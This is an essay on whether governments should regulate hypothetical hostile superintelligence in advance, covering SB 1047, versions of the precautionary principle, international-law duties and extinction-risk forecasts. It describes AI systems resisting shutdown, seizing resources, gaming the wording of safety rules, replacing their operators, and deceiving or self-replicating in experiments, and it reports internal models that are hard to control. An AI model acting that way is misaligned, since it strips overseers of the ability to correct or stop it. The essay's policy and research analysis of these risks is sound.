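# Precautionary Governance of Possible Superintelligence: Whether to Regulate Hostile Self-Improving AI Before It Exists

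## The question and the systems it concerns

In a June 2024 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener as a safeguard against catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" (*SB 1047*, 2024). The question, disputed in law, ethics and policy, is whether governments should write rules now against AI systems that could improve themselves, exceed human abilities and act against human interests, although nobody has shown that such a system exists. Anticipatory regulation means binding rules that a government adopts before the system or harm they address has appeared.

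Laws often cover things that nobody has made yet. Drug approval rules, for example, apply to future drugs. But drug regulators know from earlier drugs how they can injure people, and they can require a trial of each new one. Legislators writing rules for a hostile superintelligence have no example to test and no past injuries to study, so they have to define their target by a measurable proxy. SB 1047 used the computing power and cost of training a model. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which supported the bill, acknowledged that models did not yet have the extreme capabilities that worried its supporters, but said that models trained in the next couple of years might.

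The phrase also covers more than superintelligence, since a model not yet known to exist need not be superintelligent or hostile. SB 1047 listed mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, which people could bring about with a model's help, as well as serious crimes that a model commits autonomously. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a legal duty to regulate against human extinction by AI. They attribute the phrase to the Act, but their footnote cites a legislative analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He then convened a working group on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), as the committee recounted in *SB 53* (2025).

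### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks, though some statutes define the word differently. Neither term implies consciousness. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio judges both by what a system can achieve on cognitive tasks, excluding physical work.

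In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement speeds the next. According to Bengio, this could start before AI matches people at everything. Hundreds of thousands of copies of a system as good as the best human AI researchers could work without rest to build a more capable system, perhaps reaching superintelligence within months. Whether each improvement would speed the next depends on returns, meaning how much ability a system gains from the work it puts into its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of AI risk since the 2000s, wrote a long paper on those returns and called the question an open problem.

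A hostile system is one whose goals lead it to act against human interests and resist correction. A system can be hostile without hating anyone, even if its goal doesn't mention people. Suppose a company tells a very capable system to make as many paperclips as it can. The system can make more with more metal and electricity, so it takes both from people who need them. Being switched off would stop production, so it keeps people away from the off switch. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky's version of this example, agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice".

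Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Published definitions disagree on whether the state must be lasting. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts only scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), that wording does not necessarily mean the loss is irreversible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that some loss of control is possible with systems far below superintelligence, and has been for a long time.

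An existential risk, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. A loss of control that people reverse after great harm is a disaster but not an existential one. A permanent loss may be existential even if everybody survives, since *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists the complete marginalisation of humanity among the outcomes for such cases.

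### Where the idea came from

The worry that machines will take control is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) starts a timeline of it with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to gain supremacy and recommended destroying every one of them. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

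In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He was hopeful about this, and organism.earth's collection of quotes from Irving John Good places the passage beside his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) reproduces. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, and nobody did. Muehlhauser records that by 1970 Good was arguing that even a small chance of such a machine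 justified discussing safeguards early, and that he wanted an association to do it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely and that a powerful system without the right goals would be fatal. Legislation played a small part in the chapter. He thought it far easier to raise a hundred million dollars for research than to push through a global political change. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to many more readers.

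In 2017 the entrepreneur Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a rare case where we should be proactive in regulation instead of reactive", because reactive rules would come too late. Reason magazine's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle* responded within days. It accepted that a superintelligence intent on eliminating people might be a long-run risk, but denied that this prospect justified slowing down the merely competent AI of the near term.

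### AI in December 2026

The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. One of these, from OpenAI, disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Ability remains uneven. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on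 tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. AI already helps to improve AI by writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research, but people still supply much of the judgement. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that two models could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

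### The argument in five premises

The case for anticipatory regulation rests on five premises:

1. People may build systems that improve themselves and become superintelligent.
2. Such systems may be hostile and hard to correct.
3. The harm they did would be irreversible.
4. Conclusive evidence of the danger may come too late to act on.
5. Measures available now would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

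If all five premises hold, governments have reason to adopt those measures now. Premises worded with "may" are easy to accept, but they leave open how likely a danger must be before a legislature should act on it. Druzin and colleagues point out that most experts who warn of an existential threat from AI claim only that nobody can discount it, not that it is highly probable. An opponent can therefore accept every "may" and still argue that the danger is too unlikely to justify legislation.

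People who think that machines will never match human intelligence, or not for centuries, deny premise 1. Bengio finds that they tend to confuse consciousness, "true" intelligence and capability, when only capability matters to the danger. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made outright denial hard to defend. Others expect AGI but doubt that anything can go far beyond human ability. Bengio thinks such a limit is very unlikely, and adds that AI matching the best human AI researchers would be enough to make the dangerous scenarios possible.

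Some opponents of Premise 2 expect a very intelligent system to be kind, and others trust companies, existing law or monitoring to keep systems well behaved. Bengio answers both by pointing out that engineers design how a system learns but do not directly design what it does. Developers can give it a main goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language, but when the goal is hard to reach while obeying every reading of the rules, the system has a reason to search for a reading that allows it to reach the goal, much as a company's lawyers do. Wrong goals can also arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with its developers' intentions,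 but it was not hostile, because it did nothing to resist correction.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence that real systems would resist human control. It graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. The grades reflected whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had a result that would carry over to real use. The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", and six of the properties received that grade. The evidence was mixed for autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself elsewhere, and leaned against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

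The verdict rates the strength of the evidence rather than estimating a probability. The rating is low mainly because the experiments were artificial, not because they came out negative. Three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the modest finding does not come from people inclined to dismiss the danger. The verdict covers only systems available up to mid-2025. It is enough to support the word "may" in premise 2, but little more.

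Opponents of premise 3 think that people could recover. Their simplest argument is that somebody would switch the machine off. Muehlhauser quotes Good's 1970 reply that the machine could recommend who should operate it and later replace those operators with robots. Another argument is that if everyone had an AGI, the many well-behaved ones would defeat the few bad ones. Bengio objects that this depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and that a system using an engineered disease might strike before anyone found a cure. Anyone who defines loss of control as irreversible makes premise 3 true by definition, but must still argue that such a loss could happen.

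The people who oppose Premise 4 think AGI is possible but decades away. They expect to have time to watch the technology develop and regulate what actually appears. Bengio replies that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and that laws, agencies and treaties take years or even decades to set up. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may be unable to run fully realistic tests for the most dangerous properties, a problem that more time might not solve.

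Premise 5 faces the most varied opposition, none of which depends on superintelligence being safe. *Reason* objects that regulation would mean losing benefits such as self-driving cars and machines that diagnose illness, and thinks that researchers are already working on the distant risk without a regulator's help. Some fear that restraint in the West would let China take the lead. Others, who want strict rules on AI, worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms.

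Another objection is that the measures would not work. A letter to Senator Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats in August 2024, firmly supported governing AI against "demonstrable risks" but argued that the science of AI safety was too immature for SB 1047 and that the bill would bind companies to guidance that did not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had judged the bill's requirements "not onerous" because its risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Both views could be partly right, because a general guideline can exist long before there is a standard test for whether a model meets it.

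## What the precautionary principle says and whether it binds states

Many supporters of early rules invoke the precautionary principle to answer the objection that nobody has shown a hostile superintelligence to be possible. Under its best-known version, scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. German officials based environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s. Variations had appeared in at least fourteen international documents by the time the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued against it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The wording matters because some versions would leave a legislature almost free to ignore superintelligence, while others would oblige it to stop development altogether.

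### Harm, knowledge and remedy

Most versions of the precautionary principle consist of a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. The harm condition sets how bad the feared outcome must be, and the knowledge condition sets how much evidence is needed that it could happen. When a threat meets both conditions, the remedy applies. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel credits earlier writers with this analysis and builds on it.

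In Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. The threatened harm must meet a demanding standard, but the evidence for it can fall well short of certainty. The principle requires little of governments, which give up only one excuse for delay. This is the weak version of the principle, and Sunstein counts it among those to which "no reasonable person could object". It limits which arguments people may use rather than prescribing what they should do, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists such "argumentative" versions separately from decision rules.

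The strong version of the principle requires governments to act. The international lawyer Arie Trouwborst, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, holds that effective and proportional action "must be taken" whenever there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible environmental harm. Sunstein criticizes a stricter version, which requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive.

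Another version of the principle shifts the burden of proof. Normally officials who want to restrict an activity have to show that it is dangerous, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the activity goes ahead. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and declared that the proponent of a threatening activity should carry the burden instead. They also set a lower threshold for harm than Rio's, since any threat of harm to health or the environment was enough. The UN General Assembly had gone about as far in 1982, when its World Charter for Nature recommended that activities "should not proceed" until people fully understand their potential adverse effects.

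Sunstein treats burden reversal as a feature of the strong version, but one can exist without the other. Under Trouwborst's formulation, a government must act against a danger once someone has shown reasonable grounds for concern.

### What each version would require for superintelligence

Human extinction is serious and irreversible, so it meets the harm condition, except perhaps in texts that mention only the environment. The knowledge condition is harder to meet. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, doubts that the science of AI meets it, because experts disagree so strongly about the technology's future dangers and benefits. But governments wrote the Rio condition for cases in which scientists disagree. The "weakly plausible" evidence for loss of control that Uuk and colleagues reviewed would probably meet that condition. It is less clear whether this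 evidence gives reasonable grounds for concern about superintelligence, because it comes from much weaker systems.

A legislature that accepted the weak version could not shelve a bill merely because the danger is unproven. During the debate on SB 1047, the Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, said that it forced developers into "speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". Under the weak version, this objection would fail if it meant only that the evidence is incomplete, but if it meant that there is no evidence at all, the bill's supporters would still have to show some.

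The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047 would discourage innovation. The Rio text doesn't rule out that objection, because it covers only cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues reply that a measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach its goal, even if no one has shown that its benefits exceed its costs. On their reading, a legislator could ask for a cheaper bill but would find it harder to object to having a bill at all. Even so, a legislature could accept the weak version of the principle and keep voting down AI bills for reasons other than uncertainty.

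It could also respond with something much milder than SB 1047. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might support only more research, somewhat stronger evidence disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. On that scale, a grade of "weakly plausible" would justify paying for research and perhaps making laboratories disclose what they find, but not licensing. But the scale leaves out how bad the harm would be, and people who fear extinction would want that to count.

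Under the strong version, the legislature would have to pass some kind of law. Sunstein describes several tools, most of them from a list by the law professor Richard Stewart. For AI, a disclosure rule might require laboratories to publish their safety tests. A best-technology rule would require them to use the best safeguards available unless they could show that their models posed no appreciable risk. A margin-of-safety rule would keep models well below the level of ability at which researchers expect danger, which would work only if someone could identify that level. The most severe tool would prohibit a system until the people who want to build it show that it poses no appreciable risk.

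Reversing the burden of proof leads to that kind of prohibition. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), an article on superintelligence and legal personality, reports that in late 2025 about 68,000 people signed a "Statement on Superintelligence" calling for a ban on its development until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The requirement of public support went beyond the Wingspread group's position, because a developer cannot meet it by proving something. Sunstein observes that the effect of reversing the burden depends entirely on what the people carrying it have to show, and AI bills have set different requirements.

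People often argue about "the" precautionary principle without saying which version they mean. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, presents it only as a shift of the burden onto those who promote a technology. That version is much more drastic than the one governments agreed to at Rio.

No version of the precautionary principle specifies what counts as a single decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that each new model may be only slightly more advanced than the last. Each one then adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle would probably require a decision-maker to proceed. But the whole series might carry enough risk for the principle to recommend caution, and a regulator who judged models one at a time might never find one that called for it.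 Vredenburgh finds nothing in the principle that determines whether to assess the models separately or together, and doubts that politicians will assess them together. Legislators do have some reason to, since a statute governs a whole class of models at once.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein thinks the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action, including inaction, creates some risk. Critics more often accuse it of producing too much regulation.

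Ethics Unwrapped notes that AI has sped up vaccine development and achieved a breakthrough in modelling how proteins fold. If a legislature, fearing a hostile system, banned the training of any model more capable than today's, some medicines would arrive years later than they could have, and people would die waiting for them. Nobody knows how many, but the danger is at least scientifically plausible, so the strong version forbids the ban. It also forbids the legislature to let training continue, because one of the new models might be hostile. It even forbids a compromise, such as a year of safety tests for every model, because that would delay medicines a little and remove only part of the danger from hostile systems.

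According to Sunstein, people find the principle helpful only because they look at some risks and miss others. They dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they give more weight to harm from a new technology than to a cure that never arrives. Many also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from human meddling. They worry about whatever comes easily to mind, focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is, and overlook the side effects of regulation. All of this fits the AI debate, where people can easily picture a murderous robot from a film but not the particular patient whom a delayed drug would have saved.

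Whole countries are selective in the same way. Sunstein cites a finding that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been more cautious about mad cow disease. He doubts that any country could be cautious about everything.

Similar habits of mind can also lead people to favour doing nothing. Ethics Unwrapped suggests that opponents of regulation often give too much weight to what they can observe now, such as the profits from an AI product, and too little to a disaster that is distant or hypothetical. Psychology may explain why people on either side hold their views, but a legislature still has to determine which risk is larger.

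### Replies to the objection

Steel presents the critics' case as a dilemma. They argue that the weak version is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version contradicts itself. Sunstein is kinder to the weak version. He cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem, so the weak version is worth stating even if it is a truism.

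Defenders of the strong version commonly try to escape the contradiction by requiring a threat to be minimally plausible before the principle applies. Sunstein grants such a threshold, to spare the principle from absurdity, but thinks that paralysis follows anyway. Steel agrees that a threshold is not enough, because the contradiction returns whenever the remedy's side effects also meet it. Delays to new medicines, a possible side effect of regulating AI, would easily do so. There is better evidence that AI helps to develop medicines than that a superintelligence would be hostile, so raising the threshold could leave the principle supporting only the case against regulation.

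The philosopher Per Sandin proposed judging a precaution only by the danger that prompted it. On this view, prescribing antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel answers that nobody has justified ignoring resistance when deciding how doctors should prescribe. A legislature that considered only the danger of hostile AI, and ignored how regulation might affect medicine, would make the same mistake.

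Other philosophers use the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it to try to show that harm from a dangerous technology matters more than the benefits people lose by going without it. Steel thinks this fails because regulating is itself an act of government. If a legislature stopped a line of medical research, it would cause the delay itself, whereas if a company's hostile system did harm, the legislature would have failed to prevent it.

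In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the law professor Noah Sachs (2011) defends burden reversal because firms that must show their products are safe have to research the risks. This argument has some force for AI, since the laboratories have the strongest models and know most about them. But it does not remove the contradiction, because requiring proof of safety still delays medicines.

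Steel's answer is proportionality, the requirement that a remedy match the threat. Governments have many options short of a ban. The European Commission included this idea in guidelines in 2000, under which officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and Sunstein thought the guidelines mostly sensible. But even a light remedy could do enough harm to trigger the principle, so Steel thinks the idea needs more work. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means applying the same test to the remedy as to the threat, so that no version of the principle recommends a precaution it also recommends against. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the remedies that pass.

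For superintelligence, the result depends on how high a legislature sets the harm condition. If any serious harm to health counts, a ban on more capable models fails the test because the ban itself could cause many deaths by delaying medicines. A duty to report dangerous incidents would pass, since reporting seems very unlikely to kill anyone. If only extinction or something equally permanent counts, delayed medicines no longer trigger the principle, and even a ban might pass. Opponents would then have to argue that the ban could itself lead to a catastrophe, perhaps by holding back AI that might help reverse climate change, or by letting a more reckless state take the lead.

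The paralysis objection therefore defeats a precautionary principle that any possible harm can trigger, but not one that governments reserve for catastrophes and also apply to their own remedies. Even with the narrower principle, a legislature still needs a rule of choice to decide how many delayed medicines to accept for the sake of safety, such as maximin or the separate principle for catastrophes that Sunstein later proposed.

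### The case for a legal duty

A government that rejects the precautionary principle as advice could still be bound by it as law. International law has no legislature, so its rules come mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them; custom, which is general practice that states accept as law; and general principles. Druzin and colleagues consider precaution to be one of these general principles already, and they derive a duty to regulate AI from it.

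Druzin and colleagues sort risks by the state of the science. Scientists agree that some risks exist, accept others as possible without knowing how likely they are, and disagree about whether others exist at all. They put extinction by AI in the last group and argue that precaution applies even there. They compare the situation to the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the evidence for human-made warming was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador, speaking for small island states, told the negotiators that they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

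They cite treaties in which states have accepted precaution, including agreements on the ozone layer, climate change, marine pollution and biodiversity. They conclude from these treaties and from broad state practice that precaution has become a general principle of environmental law.

AI is not an environmental hazard in the ordinary sense, so the precautionary principle covers it only if the principle applies beyond environmental protection. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that lets members adopt provisional food-safety and plant-health measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The European Union's General Court has extended precaution to public health and consumer safety within EU law. Druzin and colleagues also appeal to the principle's purpose. The governments at Rio declared that human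 beings were at the centre of their concerns, and if precaution exists to protect people, it would be odd to exclude a technology that might kill all of them.

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law requires states to take precautions, not just permits them to, because states have a duty of due diligence. This duty requires reasonable care but does not require states to guarantee a result. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring mining on the ocean floor fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. If the same standard applied to AI, a state with leading laboratories could not ignore the scientists who warn of extinction. In an earlier dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant, the tribunal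 held that prudence required the two states to exchange information about the risks. Druzin and colleagues infer that states would have to cooperate over AI as well.

The last part of the argument is the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. Druzin and colleagues choose human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that hear complaints, whereas it might be hard to find an international court with jurisdiction over precaution and AI. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but states have a duty to protect people from others, including private firms. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2019 that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies.

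The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of these activities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have the same duty for AI, though they leave the content of the rules to others.

### What the authorities support

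Druzin and colleagues themselves cite most of the contrary authorities in footnotes. In 2006 a WTO panel in a dispute over European approvals of genetically modified products reported that the legal debate about the principle's status was continuing, and that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary international law. The seabed chamber went a little further in 2011, but described only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law.

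In July 2025 the ICJ (International Court of Justice) advised the UN General Assembly on states' obligations over climate change. The opinion is not binding, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) calls it authoritative guidance. The judges agreed with the seabed chamber that precaution is an integral part of due diligence under the duty to prevent significant environmental harm, which is customary law. This answers much of the panel's doubt. But the judges described precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting and applying other rules, whereas they declared that the duty to cooperate in protecting the environment "forms part of customary international law". Precaution as a guiding principle therefore depends on another rule, and nobody has yet established one that covers extinction by AI.

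Extending the principle beyond the environment is the weakest step. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, ruling on a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, said that the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. Trouwborst, who believes that states must act on environmental threats, wrote in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. These statements are old, but the ICJ did not contradict them, since every duty it tied to precaution concerned environmental harm.

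States have accepted precaution for food safety and chemicals, but they did so by agreeing to particular treaties. The nearest treaty for AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, under which each party must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the convention does not specifically address existential risk.

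If a court did extend due diligence to AI, states could breach their duty before any disaster happened. The international lawyer Jutta Brunnée, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Harm Prevention under Customary International Law* (2025), stresses the ICJ's finding that a state's failure to take appropriate action can be wrongful whether or not it causes harm. The amount of care due would still be uncertain, because the ICJ makes it depend on the probability and seriousness of the harm combined. Extinction is as serious as harm can be, but there is no agreement on its probability. The court demanded stringent care over the climate because the danger there is "indisputably established", which is not true of hostile superintelligence. It also held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. A duty to investigate would therefore be the easiest part of the claim to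 defend, while a duty to license or ban AI development would need much stronger support.

Burden reversal has the least support. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on their shared river, the ICJ said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the states' treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that burden reversal lacks sufficient international support, but they favour it for AI because developers are best placed to understand what their products might do.

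The right to life is a firmer legal basis, since states clearly have a duty to protect people from dangerous private activities. The difficulty is showing that the harm is foreseeable. People already know how a waste site or a reservoir can kill, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a superintelligence. In cases about protecting particular individuals from attack, the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate" risk. Druzin and colleagues reasonably reply that dangers to a whole society need a broader test.

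Their best evidence for a broader test comes from environmental cases. The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach when discussing environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. In a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, it also considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time for protective measures. A government could make the same argument about superintelligence as long as it believed the danger was years away.

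States that want to regulate are in a much better legal position than people who want to force them to. In the hormones case, the Appellate Body accepted that responsible governments may act in good faith on a minority opinion from "qualified and respected sources", and it took the same view in a 2001 dispute over asbestos. The EU's Court of Justice allows restrictive measures when studies cannot settle whether a risk exists, as long as the measures are objective and do not discriminate. A state that restricted foreign AI models could cite these rulings if a trading partner complained, and it could certainly find qualified scientists who fear extinction. It would still have to follow the ordinary terms of its treaties. The Europeans lost the hormones case because they had not based their ban on a proper risk assessment.

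## Whether estimates of extinction risk can justify law

In the ICJ's view, states owe more care as a harm becomes more probable, so anyone who wants a law to prevent extinction by AI eventually has to say how probable extinction is. Supporters often quote a number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) think legislators should ignore these numbers because nobody has a reliable way to estimate them. They object to laws that rely on forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic activity or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

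Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that it should not act on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In their view, a probability alone is not an explanation. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would want to see the evidence. They apply the same standard to proposals to restrict the open release of AI models. Such a law would burden some people much more than others, and those most burdened could fairly ask where the probability behind it came from.

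### Where a probability could come from

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers estimate the chance that a driver will crash by induction from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Nobody can prove that a reference class is the right one, but for drivers the choice makes only a modest difference. Choosing one is harder for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have treated its exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The choice is harder still for extinction by AI, where forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none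 of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Even a large reference class may not include events big enough to support an estimate of extinction risk. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* uses a dataset of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which deaths follow a regular curve, and extends the curve to the death of the whole human race. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the attacks in the data span three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more, so a very slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. AI has killed too few people to plot even the first part of such a curve.

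Deduction works fairly well for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to calculate how often large ones should happen. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is shaky and has no bearing on loss of control. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people still lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement.

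The remaining basis for these estimates is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object to it largely because forecasters' estimates differ so widely.

### What forecasters have estimated

Their figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). They spent months forecasting and trying to change one another's minds. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave 1% or more.

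Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of models. Participants suggested that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, killing everyone by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

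How an organiser asks the question can matter more than who answers it. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 2%. It later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the odds as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, according to *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

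Surveys of AI researchers have similar problems. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper also shows how much the results depend on who answers, since the audience at its own event, at Harvard, had a median of about 50%. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts acknowledges that framing affects the answers and says it keeps several framings for that reason. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that such surveys build the existential-risk view into their questions. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about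 the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London later approached over 4,000 researchers and found that, on the whole, they were not concerned about this threat.

The newest comparable forecasts come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates under slow progress, where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

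| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% and the 3% from 2022 don't show that experts have become more afraid, because the 10% is for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and the 3% is for one that kills everyone. A sudden extinction would count as one of the catastrophes in the table, so the experts' median for it can't be higher than the figures there and may be far lower.

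Expectations about the technology itself have risen. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their ratings of AI's likely effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100.

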